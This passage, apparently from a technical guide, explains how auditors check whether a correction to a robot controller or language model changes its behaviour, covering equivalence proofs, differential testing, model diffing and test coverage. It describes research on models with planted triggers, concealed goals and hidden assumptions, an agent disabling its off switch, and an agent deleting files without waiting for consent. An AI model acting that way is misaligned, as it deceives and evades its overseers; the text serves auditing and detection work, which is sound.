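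*MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) instead saves contradictions found in the first proof. For example, that proof may have shown that an unsafe output is impossible whenever a certain neuron is off. The method checks whether this still holds in the compressed network and, if so, skips every case in which the neuron is off. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) calculates how far the weights can change before an old proof might fail. An update within this margin needs no new proof. Together with other shortcuts, this made verification up to 100 times faster.

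These methods prove that a particular requirement still holds after an update, but not that the two versions agree, since both could meet the requirement in different ways. In the acceptance criterion, they are most useful for the row on behaviour that must stay the same, if the checker can write that behaviour as a requirement.

For the row on required new behaviour, the checker must prove that the new version stops for everyone in the stated region, and find an input in that region on which the old version fails to stop. If the checker instead proves that the old version already stopped throughout the region, the correction wasn't needed there.

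### What no procedure can decide

No procedure can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they behave alike. To see why, take any program P and build two controllers for the robot. The old one always drives on when somebody crosses its path. The new one does the same but also runs the next step of P each time, and once P has finished, it stops for people. If people keep crossing its path forever, the two controllers will eventually behave differently if and only if P finishes. A procedure that could compare any two controllers could therefore tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can solve this problem, known as the halting problem.

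Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, studies agents that an attacker may have modified in any way. Nayebi uses a similar construction to show that no procedure can decide, for all such agents, whether they will ever violate corrigibility, for example by disabling their off switch. For any program P, Nayebi describes an agent that does something forbidden if P finishes and otherwise stays idle. Deciding whether this agent will ever misbehave means deciding whether P finishes, which no procedure can do for every program. Nayebi extends the result to several proposed methods of oversight, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge.

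These results rule out a procedure that works for every program, but a checker may still be able to prove that one particular correction is empty. For correction C, the checker only has to search the robot's code for anything that reads the label and find that no movement rule does. The checker can therefore reasonably ask the maker to put corrections in a form that is easy to compare. If correction B is a separate rule that makes the robot stop when a person is within 2 metres, the two versions can only start to act differently where that rule applies, so the checker doesn't need to compare the neural networks behind it.

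The proofs also depend on unlimited time. If the operating conditions last one year and the robot makes ten decisions a second, it makes a limited number of decisions, about 315 million. For any one sequence of sensor readings, a checker could run both controllers to the end and compare them, as long as neither acts at random and each decision takes a limited time. The remaining obstacle is the number of possible sequences.

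Nayebi similarly looks only at a fixed number of steps. An agent counts as safe if its probability of a violation within those steps is zero. The proposed test simulates the agent many times, adds random noise to each result to protect private data, and averages the results. The agent passes if the average is below one quarter. The running time grows only moderately with the size of the agent and the number of steps.

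However, the test is weaker than the definition. It works well if an agent misbehaves either never or in nearly every run. An agent that misbehaves in one run in ten would usually pass, although its probability of a violation is not zero. A checker who used the same test to compare two versions would miss most rare effects. For example, when the office door is sometimes open, correction A matters on one trip in 10,000, so the average would be far below one quarter.

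Nayebi says overseers can restrict the kinds of agent they allow, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on several layers of incentives, detection and response. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to accept the restriction in practice. Restricting a single correction is more realistic than restricting a whole agent, because the maker can keep the correction simple even if the rest of the system is complicated.

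### What is possible but can take too long

For two fixed ReLU networks and a set of inputs with flat sides, such as a box, a procedure can always determine whether the networks agree on the whole set. Each neuron is either on or off, so there are finitely many on-off patterns. Within one pattern both networks are linear, and standard methods can quickly check whether they disagree anywhere. But two networks with 300 neurons each have up to 2⁶⁰⁰ patterns, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰.

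Better methods skip most of the patterns, but some problems will probably always be hard. Teuber and colleagues proved that checking Top-1 equivalence is *coNP-complete*, as earlier work had shown for ε-equivalence. Problems in the class coNP have a short proof whenever the answer is no. Here the proof is an input on which the networks disagree, which anyone can check by running both. "Complete" means the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. If a method were fast in all cases, P would equal NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

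The proof turns a problem known to be hard, finding out whether a logic puzzle has a solution, into a comparison of two networks. A ReLU network can encode the puzzle so that its output g(x) is above zero exactly when x represents a solution. In a simplified version of the argument, the old robot scores driving on at 0 and stopping at −1, so it always drives on. The new robot scores driving on at 0 and stopping at g(x), so it stops exactly when x solves the puzzle. Anyone who could quickly tell whether the two robots ever choose differently could quickly tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

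This result concerns the worst case, and many real problems are easier. VeryDiff settled 303 of the 306 collision avoidance problems in the first row of the table, with a limit of two minutes for each. But a timeout doesn't show whether the versions agree, so the report should record it as undecided. Otherwise, a maker could count every timeout as agreement, or as a change in behaviour, and get the answer it wanted by choosing a slow enough tool.

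A maker who claims that a correction works can be asked for a witness, an input on which the two versions differ, because checking one takes seconds. If the maker has none after a serious search, it is worth trying to prove that the versions agree, starting with the smallest region that covers the inputs in the acceptance criterion.

### How far this is from a language model

The largest network in any of these tests, SimCert's image classifier, has five layers of 2,048 neurons and about 23 million weights. Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, more than 40,000 times as many.

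Language models are hard to check for reasons besides their size. They use an architecture called the transformer, which multiplies together values that depend on the input. The tools above handle layers with fixed weights, and Li and colleagues leave transformers to future work. A language model also writes its answer one word piece at a time and reads each piece back in before choosing the next. To prove that two versions give the same 500-piece answer, a checker would have to show that they agree at all 500 steps. The set of inputs is also hard to handle, because a user can change every word of a message, whereas SimCert's test let 30 of a picture's 1,024 pixels vary.

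The formula for carrying a difference through a layer is still useful for checking one input at a time. Suppose a correction changes the weights of one layer in a language model from W₁ to W₂. Every earlier layer computes the same values as before, so the checker can run the old model on a logged conversation, take the values h that arrive at the edited layer, and calculate (W₂ − W₁)h. If this is zero for every word piece in the conversation and in the old model's answer, the edit changed nothing in that conversation. Otherwise, the answer may still be the same, because later layers may cancel the difference or it may be too small to affect which word piece comes next. The checker then has to run both models and compare their answers.

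## Search for a reachable input on which the versions differ

In *differential testing*, testers run the old and new versions of a system on the same input and compare the outputs. Testers don't need to know the right output in advance, because any difference shows that the change affects what the system does on that input. To check a correction, they need to find only one difference, as long as the input is reachable and the difference matters. The hard part is choosing which inputs to try when the versions behave the same on almost all of them.

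A checker can start with the existing tests, since using them takes little effort. A test normally compares one version's output with an expected answer, but the checker can run it on both versions and compare everything they produce. Kuchta, Palikareva and Cadar (2018) did this in *Shadow Symbolic Execution for Testing Software Patches* for 16 changes to Coreutils, the standard Linux tools for handling files and text. The existing tests were enough to show a difference in output for 10 of the changes.

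### Steering a search towards changed code

A test can execute a changed line and still miss the effect of the change. Kuchta and colleagues give the example of a patch that changes a condition from x > 10 to x > 20. A developer who tests x = 0 and x = 30 has covered both sides of the condition, but both versions treat these values the same way. If x is an integer, the versions differ only for values from 11 to 20.

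To find such a value automatically, a tool has to reach the changed code and then make the two versions behave differently. Many tools do this with *symbolic execution*, which runs a program on an unknown x instead of a particular number. At each branch, the tool records the condition x must satisfy for the program to go that way. A constraint solver then looks for a number that satisfies all the conditions along a path.

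*KATCH* presented a tool for reaching the change. It picks the existing test that comes closest to the patch and steers from there towards changed code that no test has executed. If it gets stuck, it works out which conditions or which bytes of the input block the way, then backtracks and alters them. Cadar (2017), in *Symbolic Execution for Evolving Software*, reports results for every patch to three sets of programs over periods of 16 to 30 months:

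| Programs | Patches | Changed code reached by existing tests | Reached with KATCH as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindUtils | 125 | 63% | 87% |
| DiffUtils | 175 | 35% | 73% |
| BinUtils | 181 | 18% | 33% |

KATCH searched for up to 10 to 15 minutes per block of changed code. Ordinary symbolic execution, with up to 30 minutes per block in FindUtils, added only 1.2 percentage points of coverage. In BinUtils, KATCH also found 14 crash bugs but didn't reach two thirds of the changed code. Some of that code may be dead, like the branch in correction A, and some may just be hard to reach, but a failed search doesn't show which.

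In *Shadow Symbolic Execution for Better Testing of Evolving Software*, Cadar and Palikareva proposed running both versions together, with the old one "shadowing" the new. *Shadow of a Doubt* turned the idea into a tool, which Kuchta and colleagues later tested at greater length. When the two versions reach a branch, there are four possibilities: both take it, neither does, only the old one does, or only the new one does. The tool uses the constraint solver to look for inputs that produce either of the last two.

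Suppose a patch changes y = x − 1 to y = x + 1, and the next line checks whether y is greater than 7. A developer tests x = 0, 9 and 15, which cover both sides of the check, but the two versions get the same result from it each time. Only the new version passes the check when x − 1 is at most 7 and x + 1 is more than 7, which means x is 7 or 8. In this example, x = 7 makes the new version write outside an array, a bug that all three tests miss.

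With this search, Kuchta and colleagues found output differences for 12 of the 16 patches, two more than the existing tests revealed. In another comparison, which counted two of the patches twice, their tool succeeded on 14 of 18 revisions and ordinary symbolic execution on 5. Most of the 14 came from running the existing tests on both versions, so a checker should do that before setting up anything more elaborate.

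The tool looks for inputs that make the two versions take different paths through the code, but different paths often lead to the same output. For one patch to a program that prints sequences of numbers, it found 54,842 such inputs. The researchers had time to replay only about 6 per cent of them, and none of those replayed changed the output. They later raised the time limit from 2 to 48 hours per stage and tried three settings. One found 74 inputs that exposed a bug, and the other two found none. A checker whose search finds nothing should therefore report how long the search ran and how many candidates remain untested.

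The tool can also miss a correction that changes a value but not which branches the code takes. If a correction lowered the delivery robot's speed from 1 to 0.8 metres per second, both versions might follow the same path through the code, so the checker would have to compare the speeds themselves.

### Searching with a learned controller

A neural controller has no changed line to aim for, because it uses an edited weight on almost every input. The checker can instead look for inputs where the two versions' actions are far apart. If the output is a steering angle u, the quantity to increase is

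D(x) = |u_new(x) − u_old(x)|.

The checker starts from a logged input, makes a small change to it, keeps the change if D rises, and repeats. A checker with access to both networks' weights can use calculus to find the direction in which D rises fastest.

The size of the difference is a poor guide when the controller chooses between actions. The delivery robot drives on when its margin m (the score for driving on minus the score for stopping) is positive, and stops when m is negative. A better quantity to increase is

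g(x) = min(m_old(x), −m_new(x)),

which is above zero exactly when the old version drives on and the new one stops. The table shows three scenes with invented margins.

| Scene | Old margin | New margin | Change in margin | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 8.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | −5.0 |
| Person 2.1 metres away | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Person 1.9 metres away | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A search that increases g moves towards the person and finds an input on which the versions differ. A search for the largest change in margin would settle on the empty corridor, where both versions drive on. The checker swaps the two versions in the formula to find cases where only the new version drives on.

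Both searches need D to change as the input gets closer to one on which the versions differ. If correction B is a separate rule that stops the robot when a person is within 2 metres, the versions act identically at 3 metres and at 2.1 metres, so D is the same at both distances and can't guide the search. The checker should then search for inputs that meet the rule's condition by reducing the distance to the person, much as KATCH steers towards changed code.

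*Fuzzing* means running a system on many altered inputs and keeping the most interesting ones for further alteration. With an agent that acts over many steps, it's better to alter the situation at the start of a run than a state in the middle, because the agent's own actions then determine where it goes. For the delivery robot, the search could work like this:

1. Take the start of a logged trip, with the robot in room 1 and a visitor walking through room 3.
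2. Change the visitor's position, speed or clothing, or the lighting, within limits that the operating conditions allow.
3. Let the old version drive in a simulator. At every step, calculate what the new version would do, but don't carry it out.
4. Score the run by the highest value of g at any step.
5. Keep the runs with the highest scores, alter them again, and repeat.

Only the old version needs to drive, by the first-divergence result. A run of 500 steps then gives 500 comparisons. If both versions drove, their paths would separate after the first different action, and later differences might arise only because the robots were in different places. If the policy has a memory, the new version must receive the same history of observations and actions as the old one.

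A checker could also search for runs in which the new version crashes or earns little reward. This can expose dangerous behaviour, but the old version may crash in the same way, so the checker still has to run both versions.

### Letting a language model describe the differences

People usually test language models with questions they wrote in advance. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) points out that such tests cover only the risks somebody has already thought of. *Model diffing* instead looks for any systematic difference between two models.

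Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two models' answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations between users and chatbots. They asked a language model to describe how the answers to each prompt differed. They grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new model gives more dangerous advice". A judge model then tested each hypothesis on 500 other prompts. The researchers recorded its frequency, the share of prompts where the behaviour appeared, and its accuracy, the share of those cases where the behaviour appeared in the model named in the hypothesis.

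In one test, the new model had been trained on risky financial advice, which also makes a model give harmful advice on other subjects. The method correctly identified the harmful advice, with a hypothesis that had an accuracy of 100 per cent but a frequency of only 3.4 per cent (17 of the 500 prompts). It also detected an obvious side effect, a drop in average answer length from 496 tokens to 68.

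Another test used a model trained to assume that its user is a woman. The method reported shorter answers and more factual errors, but not the assumption. Kempf and colleagues checked afterwards and found that the model never put the assumption into words on these prompts, few of which gave it any reason to. The search failed to find the hidden behaviour, but its result would be useful to someone who had installed the assumption as a correction, because it shows that a sample of ordinary conversations revealed the side effects and not the intended change.

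A second method in the same study passed the answers through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. It did about as well, but its descriptions were more literal. When comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the first method identified more tables in the newer version's answers, while the second identified more of the characters that draw them. The researchers confirmed the difference by counting, finding tables in 0.7 per cent of the older version's answers and 13.9 per cent of the newer version's.

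Rare conditions are easy to miss with a fixed set of prompts. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an AI agent writes its own prompts, sends them to both models, and uses the answers to decide what to try next. It has at most ten turns and can request five answers at a time. It is instructed to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. Each comparison uses 50 separate runs. When the models were identical, the agent seldom reported a difference.

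Google DeepMind also planted differences that appeared only under certain conditions, such as avoiding the letter "e" whenever a prompt contained quotation marks. The agent was generally better at finding the changed behaviour than the condition that triggered it. For example, one model changed its Python indentation only when the prompt mentioned an animal, and the agent noticed the indentation but described it as a general habit. A prompt that shows the change is still a possible witness, but a wrong description of the trigger would mislead anyone checking where behaviour should have stayed the same. The agent also missed the assumption about the user's gender, which should affect answers to questions such as what to wear to a wedding.

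### Looking beneath the answers

Two models can give the same answer while assigning different probabilities to the words in it. At each step, a language model gives every possible next word piece a score, called a *logit*, and turns these scores into probabilities. Comparing the two models' scores can reveal changes too small to show up in a few sample answers.

Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, compared how well pairs of models predicted about 80 million words of existing text. They represented each word with 770 numbers, of which 768 described its meaning in context and two were the probabilities the models gave it. A sparse autoencoder found groups of similar words, and the researchers kept a group only if its median difference in probability exceeded 0.1 or one model's probability was typically more than 2.7 times the other's. A language model then named the groups. Larger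 models were better at predicting archaic spelling, for example, and chat-trained models were better at certain kinds of dialogue. Tjuatja and Neubig judged the results mainly by reading them, so they did not report a rate for recovering known differences. The method also measures how well the models predict other people's text, not what they would write themselves.

Other methods use activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models further trained on one narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model, before and after this training, on the first five word pieces of 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at the middle layer. They then translated this average into related words. When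 they added the average to the model's activations as it wrote, the model produced text like its training material.

An AI agent that had these results and could ask both models five questions identified the broad aim of the training in 91 per cent of cases. The best agent without the results could ask 50 questions and identified it in 39 per cent. For specific details, the figures were 30 and 1 per cent. The traces faded when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training. When half the text was unrelated, no agent's average score was higher than the score for naming the broad subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace, so the method suits a narrow correction better than a broad update.

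Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare logits instead, which works better when the training data are mixed. For each word piece v after a text x, they calculate

Δ_v(x) = (logit of v in the new model) − (logit of v in the old model).

They do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts and list the 100 word pieces whose logits rose most at each position. They then count how often each word piece is listed. In the baking tests, this method found more relevant words than the activation method at every mixture, including one with twice as much unrelated text as baking text.

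They also tried Diff Mining on a model that had been given 52 false beliefs about what AI training rewards and then trained to conceal them. Some teams of human auditors had earlier failed to discover such a model's hidden aim after tens of hours of work. Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" was in 12.5 per cent of the lists, and one belief was that recipes score better if they include it. The words found depended on the choice of text. Multilingual text produced words for colours, which pointed to a belief about answers in Spanish.

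### Exaggerating a change to make it visible

A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 answers is expensive to find by sampling. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way to make it more common. At each step, the method replaces the new model's logits with

amplified = after + α × (after − before),

where "before" and "after" are the logits of the old and new models and α is a positive number that sets the strength. It picks the next word piece from the amplified logits, adds it to the text, and repeats.

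The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the two word pieces. The formula therefore multiplies the new odds by the ratio of new to old odds, raised to the power α. Suppose training raises the odds of a harmful first word from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, a hundredfold increase. With α = 1, the formula raises the odds another hundredfold, to 1 in 100.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, reported these results:

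| Behaviour | α | Normal sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after training with 5% bad medical advice | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| A planted hostile phrase, without the trigger that should produce it | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Complying with a harmful request, 5% of the way through training | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |

In the last row, the model complied in 1 in 100 normal answers after training was complete. Amplification had given early warning of what the rest of the training would do. But if training had stopped at 5 per cent, people would have been using a model that refused in all 50,000 attempts. Goodfire warns that the method is useful for detecting behaviours but overestimates how often they occur.

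A high α can turn almost any small shift into a large one. If a correction doubles the odds of a word from 1 to 2 in a million, α = 20 multiplies the new odds by 2²⁰, or about a million. The amplified model then picks that word more often than not, while the real one still almost never does. A developer who amplified a weak safety correction might see refusals everywhere and conclude that the correction worked.

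### Why a found difference is only a candidate

Many of the inputs that search tools find could never occur in use. In the program that changed x − 1 to x + 1, the versions also disagree at x = −2,147,483,648, the smallest signed 32-bit integer, because subtracting 1 from it wraps round to a huge positive number. If x were the distance to a person in centimetres, no working sensor would report that value. Kuchta and colleagues' tool also produced a file name containing unprintable characters, on which the two versions printed different warnings. The warning concerned an option in the command, so an ordinary file name would probably show the same difference. Replacing the strange parts of an input with ordinary ones is a quick way to check whether the difference remains.

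An altered image can go wrong in three ways. It may be invalid, showing noise or a person merged with a wall. It may be a valid picture of a place the robot never enters, such as room 8. Or the alteration may have changed what the robot should do. If the search moves a visitor sideways until the new version stops and the old one doesn't, the visitor may no longer be in the robot's path, in which case stopping would be a mistake. A tool that measures how much an image resembles past ones can filter out some of the noisy images, but it may also discard rare scenes that do occur, such as a child on a tricycle.

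Other candidates come from altered versions of the model that nobody uses. Amplification changes the logits, and Minder and colleagues add numbers to the activations while the model generates text. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) includes a method that keeps only the strongest component of the change in the weights. These methods can suggest what to look for, but testers still have to check that the unaltered new version shows the behaviour.

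A difference inside the model may not change its output. If a correction raises the logit of "chocolate" by 5, the word's odds rise about 148-fold, but if they started at one in a billion, they are still only about one in 7 million. Differences in internal features can also be misleading. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, compared two versions of a model and found features that seemed to belong to only one of them. Many of these resembled features of the other version and were active in similar contexts.

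Chance can also produce inputs on which the versions seem to differ. Suppose two identical models each give an odd answer to 1 per cent of prompts, independently and at random. If a checker sends 1,000 prompts once to each model, about 20 will get an odd answer from only one of them. A search that keeps the prompts whose answers differ most will select these. Rounding can have a similar effect in ordinary programs. Cadar describes a comparison of 51 functions in a computer vision library with versions rewritten to run faster. Ten pairs disagreed, mostly because of details such as the order in which the computer rounded numbers.

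### Confirming a witness

Suppose a correction is meant to make a file-handling agent ask before it deletes anything, and a search tool has written a prompt on which the old version deletes files and the new one asks. A checker can test this candidate prompt in five steps.

1. **Isolate the correction.** Both versions should have the same instructions, tools, files and sampling settings, and differ only in the correction. Two public releases of a model usually differ in many other ways, so a difference between them doesn't show which change caused it.
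2. **Remove the search aids.** The checker turns off amplification and any changes to activations, and samples from both versions as the product would.
3. **Replay from a real starting point.** The checker takes a logged conversation, restores the files and tools as they were, and continues to the moment when the agent is about to delete something. If the tool's prompt contains anything unusual, the checker looks in the logs for a real request with the same important features. For a robot, the checker starts a simulation from a logged trip and sees whether events that the operating conditions allow can lead to the candidate scene.
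4. **Repeat the comparison.** The checker runs each version many times from that point, and also compares two batches of runs of the old version to get the noise baseline. If the old version asks in 4 and 6 of 50 runs and the new one in 44 of 50, chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the new one asks in 8, the question is still open. The runs that first drew attention to the candidate don't count, because the search selected them for being different.
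5. **Check the outcome.** The checker lets both versions continue and sees whether the files that the user wanted to keep survive. If the new version asks and then deletes them without waiting for a reply, its behaviour has changed but the outcome hasn't.

Step 3 is often the hardest, because the logs may contain no similar case. The checker can then record the input as a confirmed difference of unknown reachability and describe what would have to happen for it to occur. For the robot, that might be "a cleaner leaves the door to room 6 open". The building's staff can judge whether that happens better than a search tool can.

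The checker should save each confirmed witness with the starting state, both versions, the settings and any random seeds, so that others can replay it. Rejected candidates are also worth keeping, because the step at which they fail can show what is wrong with the correction. Candidates for correction A would fail at step 3, because the robot would have to be behind the door. Candidates for correction C would fail at step 4, because both versions would move the same way.

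## Measure whether the tests reached the affected inputs

A maker's evidence for a correction is usually passed tests rather than a confirmed witness, so the checker needs to know whether those tests included any of the inputs that the correction should affect. Coverage tools measure this well for ordinary code but poorly for neural networks, where it is better to count the situations that the tests contained.

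### Which changed lines the tests ran

*Statement coverage* is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. *Branch coverage* is the share of the possible outcomes of its decisions that occur during the tests. If the delivery robot's maker writes correction B as a rule ("if the room is 3 and a person is near, stop"), one test with a person near the robot in room 3 gives 100 per cent statement coverage. Branch coverage is 50 per cent until another test makes the condition false. The checker needs that other test too, because under the acceptance criterion the robot must drive on when nobody is near.

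The useful figure for a correction is *patch coverage*, which Zhou, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) define in *Change And Cover* as the share of the executable lines touched by a change, excluding test files, that the existing tests run. Coverage of the whole program is a poor substitute, because tests could run 99 per cent of a 10,000-line program and none of a five-line correction. Hilton, Bell and Marinov, in *A Large-Scale Study of Test Coverage Evolution*, examined 7,816 builds of 47 open-source projects and found no correlation between patch coverage and whole-program coverage, according to *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023). Google computes coverage for a billion lines of code a day, and Ivankovic, Just and Fraser (2019), in *Code coverage at Google*, say that applying it to each change under review is key to making it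 useful.

If no test runs a changed line, passing tests are no evidence about that line, because they would still pass if the maker replaced it with almost anything. Zhou and colleagues note that developers accept some gaps, for example in old code that nobody expects to change. In a short correction, though, the missed line may be the one that fixes the problem.

Such gaps are common. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, measured patch coverage for 1,877 accepted changes that AI coding agents had written:

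| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lines that existing tests ran | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Median change: share of its lines that existing tests ran | 71.1% | 0% |
| Changes with new or edited tests in which those tests raised coverage | 35.9% | 22.5% |
| Lines in error-handling blocks that no test ran | 86.0% | 81.0% |

Among the Python changes where the agent's tests did not raise coverage of the changed code, about three quarters included new tests, but those tests ran other code. The last row matters for safety because a correction to what a robot does when a sensor fails is often error-handling code.

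The problem may not be specific to AI agents. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) compared changes made with and without agents in the 95 Java projects they could build, and detected no difference in how well tests covered the changes. They also cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues, in which coding agents were good at repairing tests that failed and worst at updating tests that still passed but did not check the new behaviour. A coverage tool still counts the code these tests run as covered.

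Patch coverage can't count deleted lines, because the new version no longer contains them. If a correction removes the robot's alarm, the checker has to run the tests on the old version to see whether they reached the alarm code. Patch coverage also depends on where the test inputs come from. A simulated person in room 8 gives correction A a patch coverage of 100 per cent, even if that situation never occurs. To check for this, the checker can replay the robot's logged trips through the same coverage tool. If the tests run a line that a year of trips never runs, that line may well be a dead branch.

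### Why the figure says nothing about a retrained network

The program that runs a neural network is a short series of multiplications and additions, and all of it runs for nearly every input. In *DeepXplore*, Pei and colleagues (2017) fed ten randomly chosen inputs to each of 15 networks and reached 100 per cent line coverage on every network.

Counting changed weights instead of changed lines doesn't help. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after further training. Supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, left only 6 to 15 per cent of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96 per cent unchanged. But in a model with 8 billion weights, 81.4 per cent unchanged still means about 1.5 billion changed, and in the models examined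 layer by layer, the changes were spread over almost every layer. A question about cake recipes therefore passes through changed weights just as a request to delete files does, so test coverage of the changed weights would be 100 per cent whatever the tests contained.

Some parts of an AI system do switch on for certain inputs and stay off for others, and there the checker can count as in ordinary code:

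| Changed part | What to count |
|---|---|
| A written rule, such as "stop if a person is within 2 metres" | Tests in which the condition was true |
| A filter that blocks requests or answers | Tests in which it blocked something, and tests in which it let something through |
| One of several sub-networks, with a router choosing between them | Word pieces that the router sent to the changed sub-network |
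| Add-on weights that a product can load or leave out | Tests, and real sessions, that ran with the add-on loaded |

Counting the tests that reached a changed sub-network may reveal little, because nearly all of them may reach it. Suppose a model has 64 sub-networks in a layer and sends each word piece to 8. If the choice were random, a text of 100 pieces would miss a particular sub-network with a probability of (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about two in a million. The checker learns more by looking at whether the model used the changed sub-network on the pieces where it makes the decision that the correction concerns. For add-on weights, the most useful record is the product's own configuration, because the correction has no effect in use if the product doesn't load the add-on, even if the tests did.

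### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed a measure for the network itself. They call a neuron activated if its output exceeds a threshold t, and define *neuron coverage* as the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

NC(T) = |{n : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|.

Here T is the set of tests, N the set of neurons, and out(n, x) the output of neuron n on input x. Take a network with three neurons and these invented outputs:

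| Test scene | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Pillar | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Potted plant | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 0, the picture of the corridor covers one of the three neurons, the pillar adds a second, and the plant brings coverage to 100 per cent. Raising the threshold to 0.5 reduces the same tests' coverage to two thirds. None of the pictures contains a person, so the tests can't show whether the robot stops for people, and the checker can't learn this from either coverage figure.

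Neuron coverage does at least distinguish between test sets. The ten inputs that ran every line of code activated fewer than 34 per cent of the neurons in each network, at a threshold of 0.75. Pei and colleagues also found that two images of different handwritten digits shared an average of 46 active neurons, compared with 74 for two images of the same digit. But when they searched for inputs on which similar networks disagreed, rewarding the search for neuron coverage produced more varied results and fewer of them. Three searches found 776, 680 and 658 disagreements with the reward, and 871, 789 and 734 without it.

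Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the idea more severely. They altered two standard methods for finding inputs that fool a network so that the methods would also raise neuron coverage, and generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks. Coverage correlated strongly and positively with the tests' success in fooling the network in only 2 of 64 results, and negatively in 33. Higher coverage also went with less natural images in 44 of the 64, so a maker who tries to raise coverage may end up testing scenes that no building would produce. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had already suggested that when tests with high coverage find faults, the search for fooling inputs is more likely the reason than the coverage.

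Later measures look at how the neurons in a layer vary together. The best known, NLC, was published in 2023. For a layer with m neurons it computes

(1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|,

where cov(nᵢ, nⱼ) is the covariance of two neurons' outputs over the tests, and then adds up the layers. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, object that this isn't really a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, its variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5, although the larger set has tried everything the smaller one did. The inventors of NLC suggested ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same tests 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42 per cent below the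 highest. The final layer also contributed more than 89 per cent of the total in every network they tried. A maker could improve such a score by reordering its tests.

For language models, the clearest evidence comes from *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tried seven measures on older models, including BERT, T5 and a 7-billion-weight Llama. Ordinary test inputs often left little more to cover. They activated 100 per cent of BERT's neurons at a threshold of 0.25, and 96.6 per cent of Llama's.

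Ren and colleagues then took inputs that a model had classified correctly and altered them slightly, for example by misspelling words. Some of the altered copies made the model give a wrong answer, and others left its answer unchanged. The copies that caused errors added an average of only 0.32 per cent more coverage than the harmless ones, though they should have added much more if coverage tracked behaviour. One measure counts neurons whose output goes outside the range seen in training. For Llama, it rose from 45 to as much as 67.5 per cent when the researchers added inputs that caused errors, but harmless misspellings raised it almost as much in models of that type.

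The measures did better at detecting variety. More widely spread inputs scored higher in 26 of 33 set-ups, and test sets with a better balance of categories scored higher in 30 of 33. A very low neuron score can therefore be a sign that the tests are all alike, but a checker can't use the score to tell whether they include the inputs that a correction should affect.

A more recent measure uses concepts instead of neurons. *RACC* (2026) finds directions in a language model's activations that correspond to safety concepts, calculates how strongly each test prompt activates them, and counts the concepts and combinations of concepts that the prompts cover. It consistently beat neuron-level measures, including at identifying prompts that get round a model's safety training. This comes closer to what a checker needs, if the correction concerns one of those concepts.

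### Counting situations instead of neurons

Developers can reuse a list of situations after retraining a network, but they have to recompute a measure based on the network's structure for each new version. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl point out this drawback in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* and argue that testing gives more assurance when developers use both kinds of measure.

For a controller with a small model, the situations are its states. The delivery robot can reach ten states in the building with the door shut, and correction B should change its behaviour in only one of them, the state with a person in room 3. A test set that visits the other nine covers 90 per cent of the states, but the checker learns nothing about B from it. The checker should therefore measure coverage against the inputs in the second row of the acceptance criterion, excluding any that the robot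 can't reach. By that measure, this test set covers 0 out of 1. It's also better to count the states that the robot drives into during a simulated trip than those in which a tester places it, since a tester can place it behind the shut door.

When a state includes distances or speeds, the checker has to divide them into ranges, and a test can count as covering a range without reaching the inputs the correction affects. If the robot already stops below 1 metre and the correction only makes it stop at exactly 1 metre too, a test at 0.7 metres counts as covering the range from 0.5 to 1 metre, even though both versions stop at 0.7 metres. The tests need to include the threshold itself and a point on either side of it.

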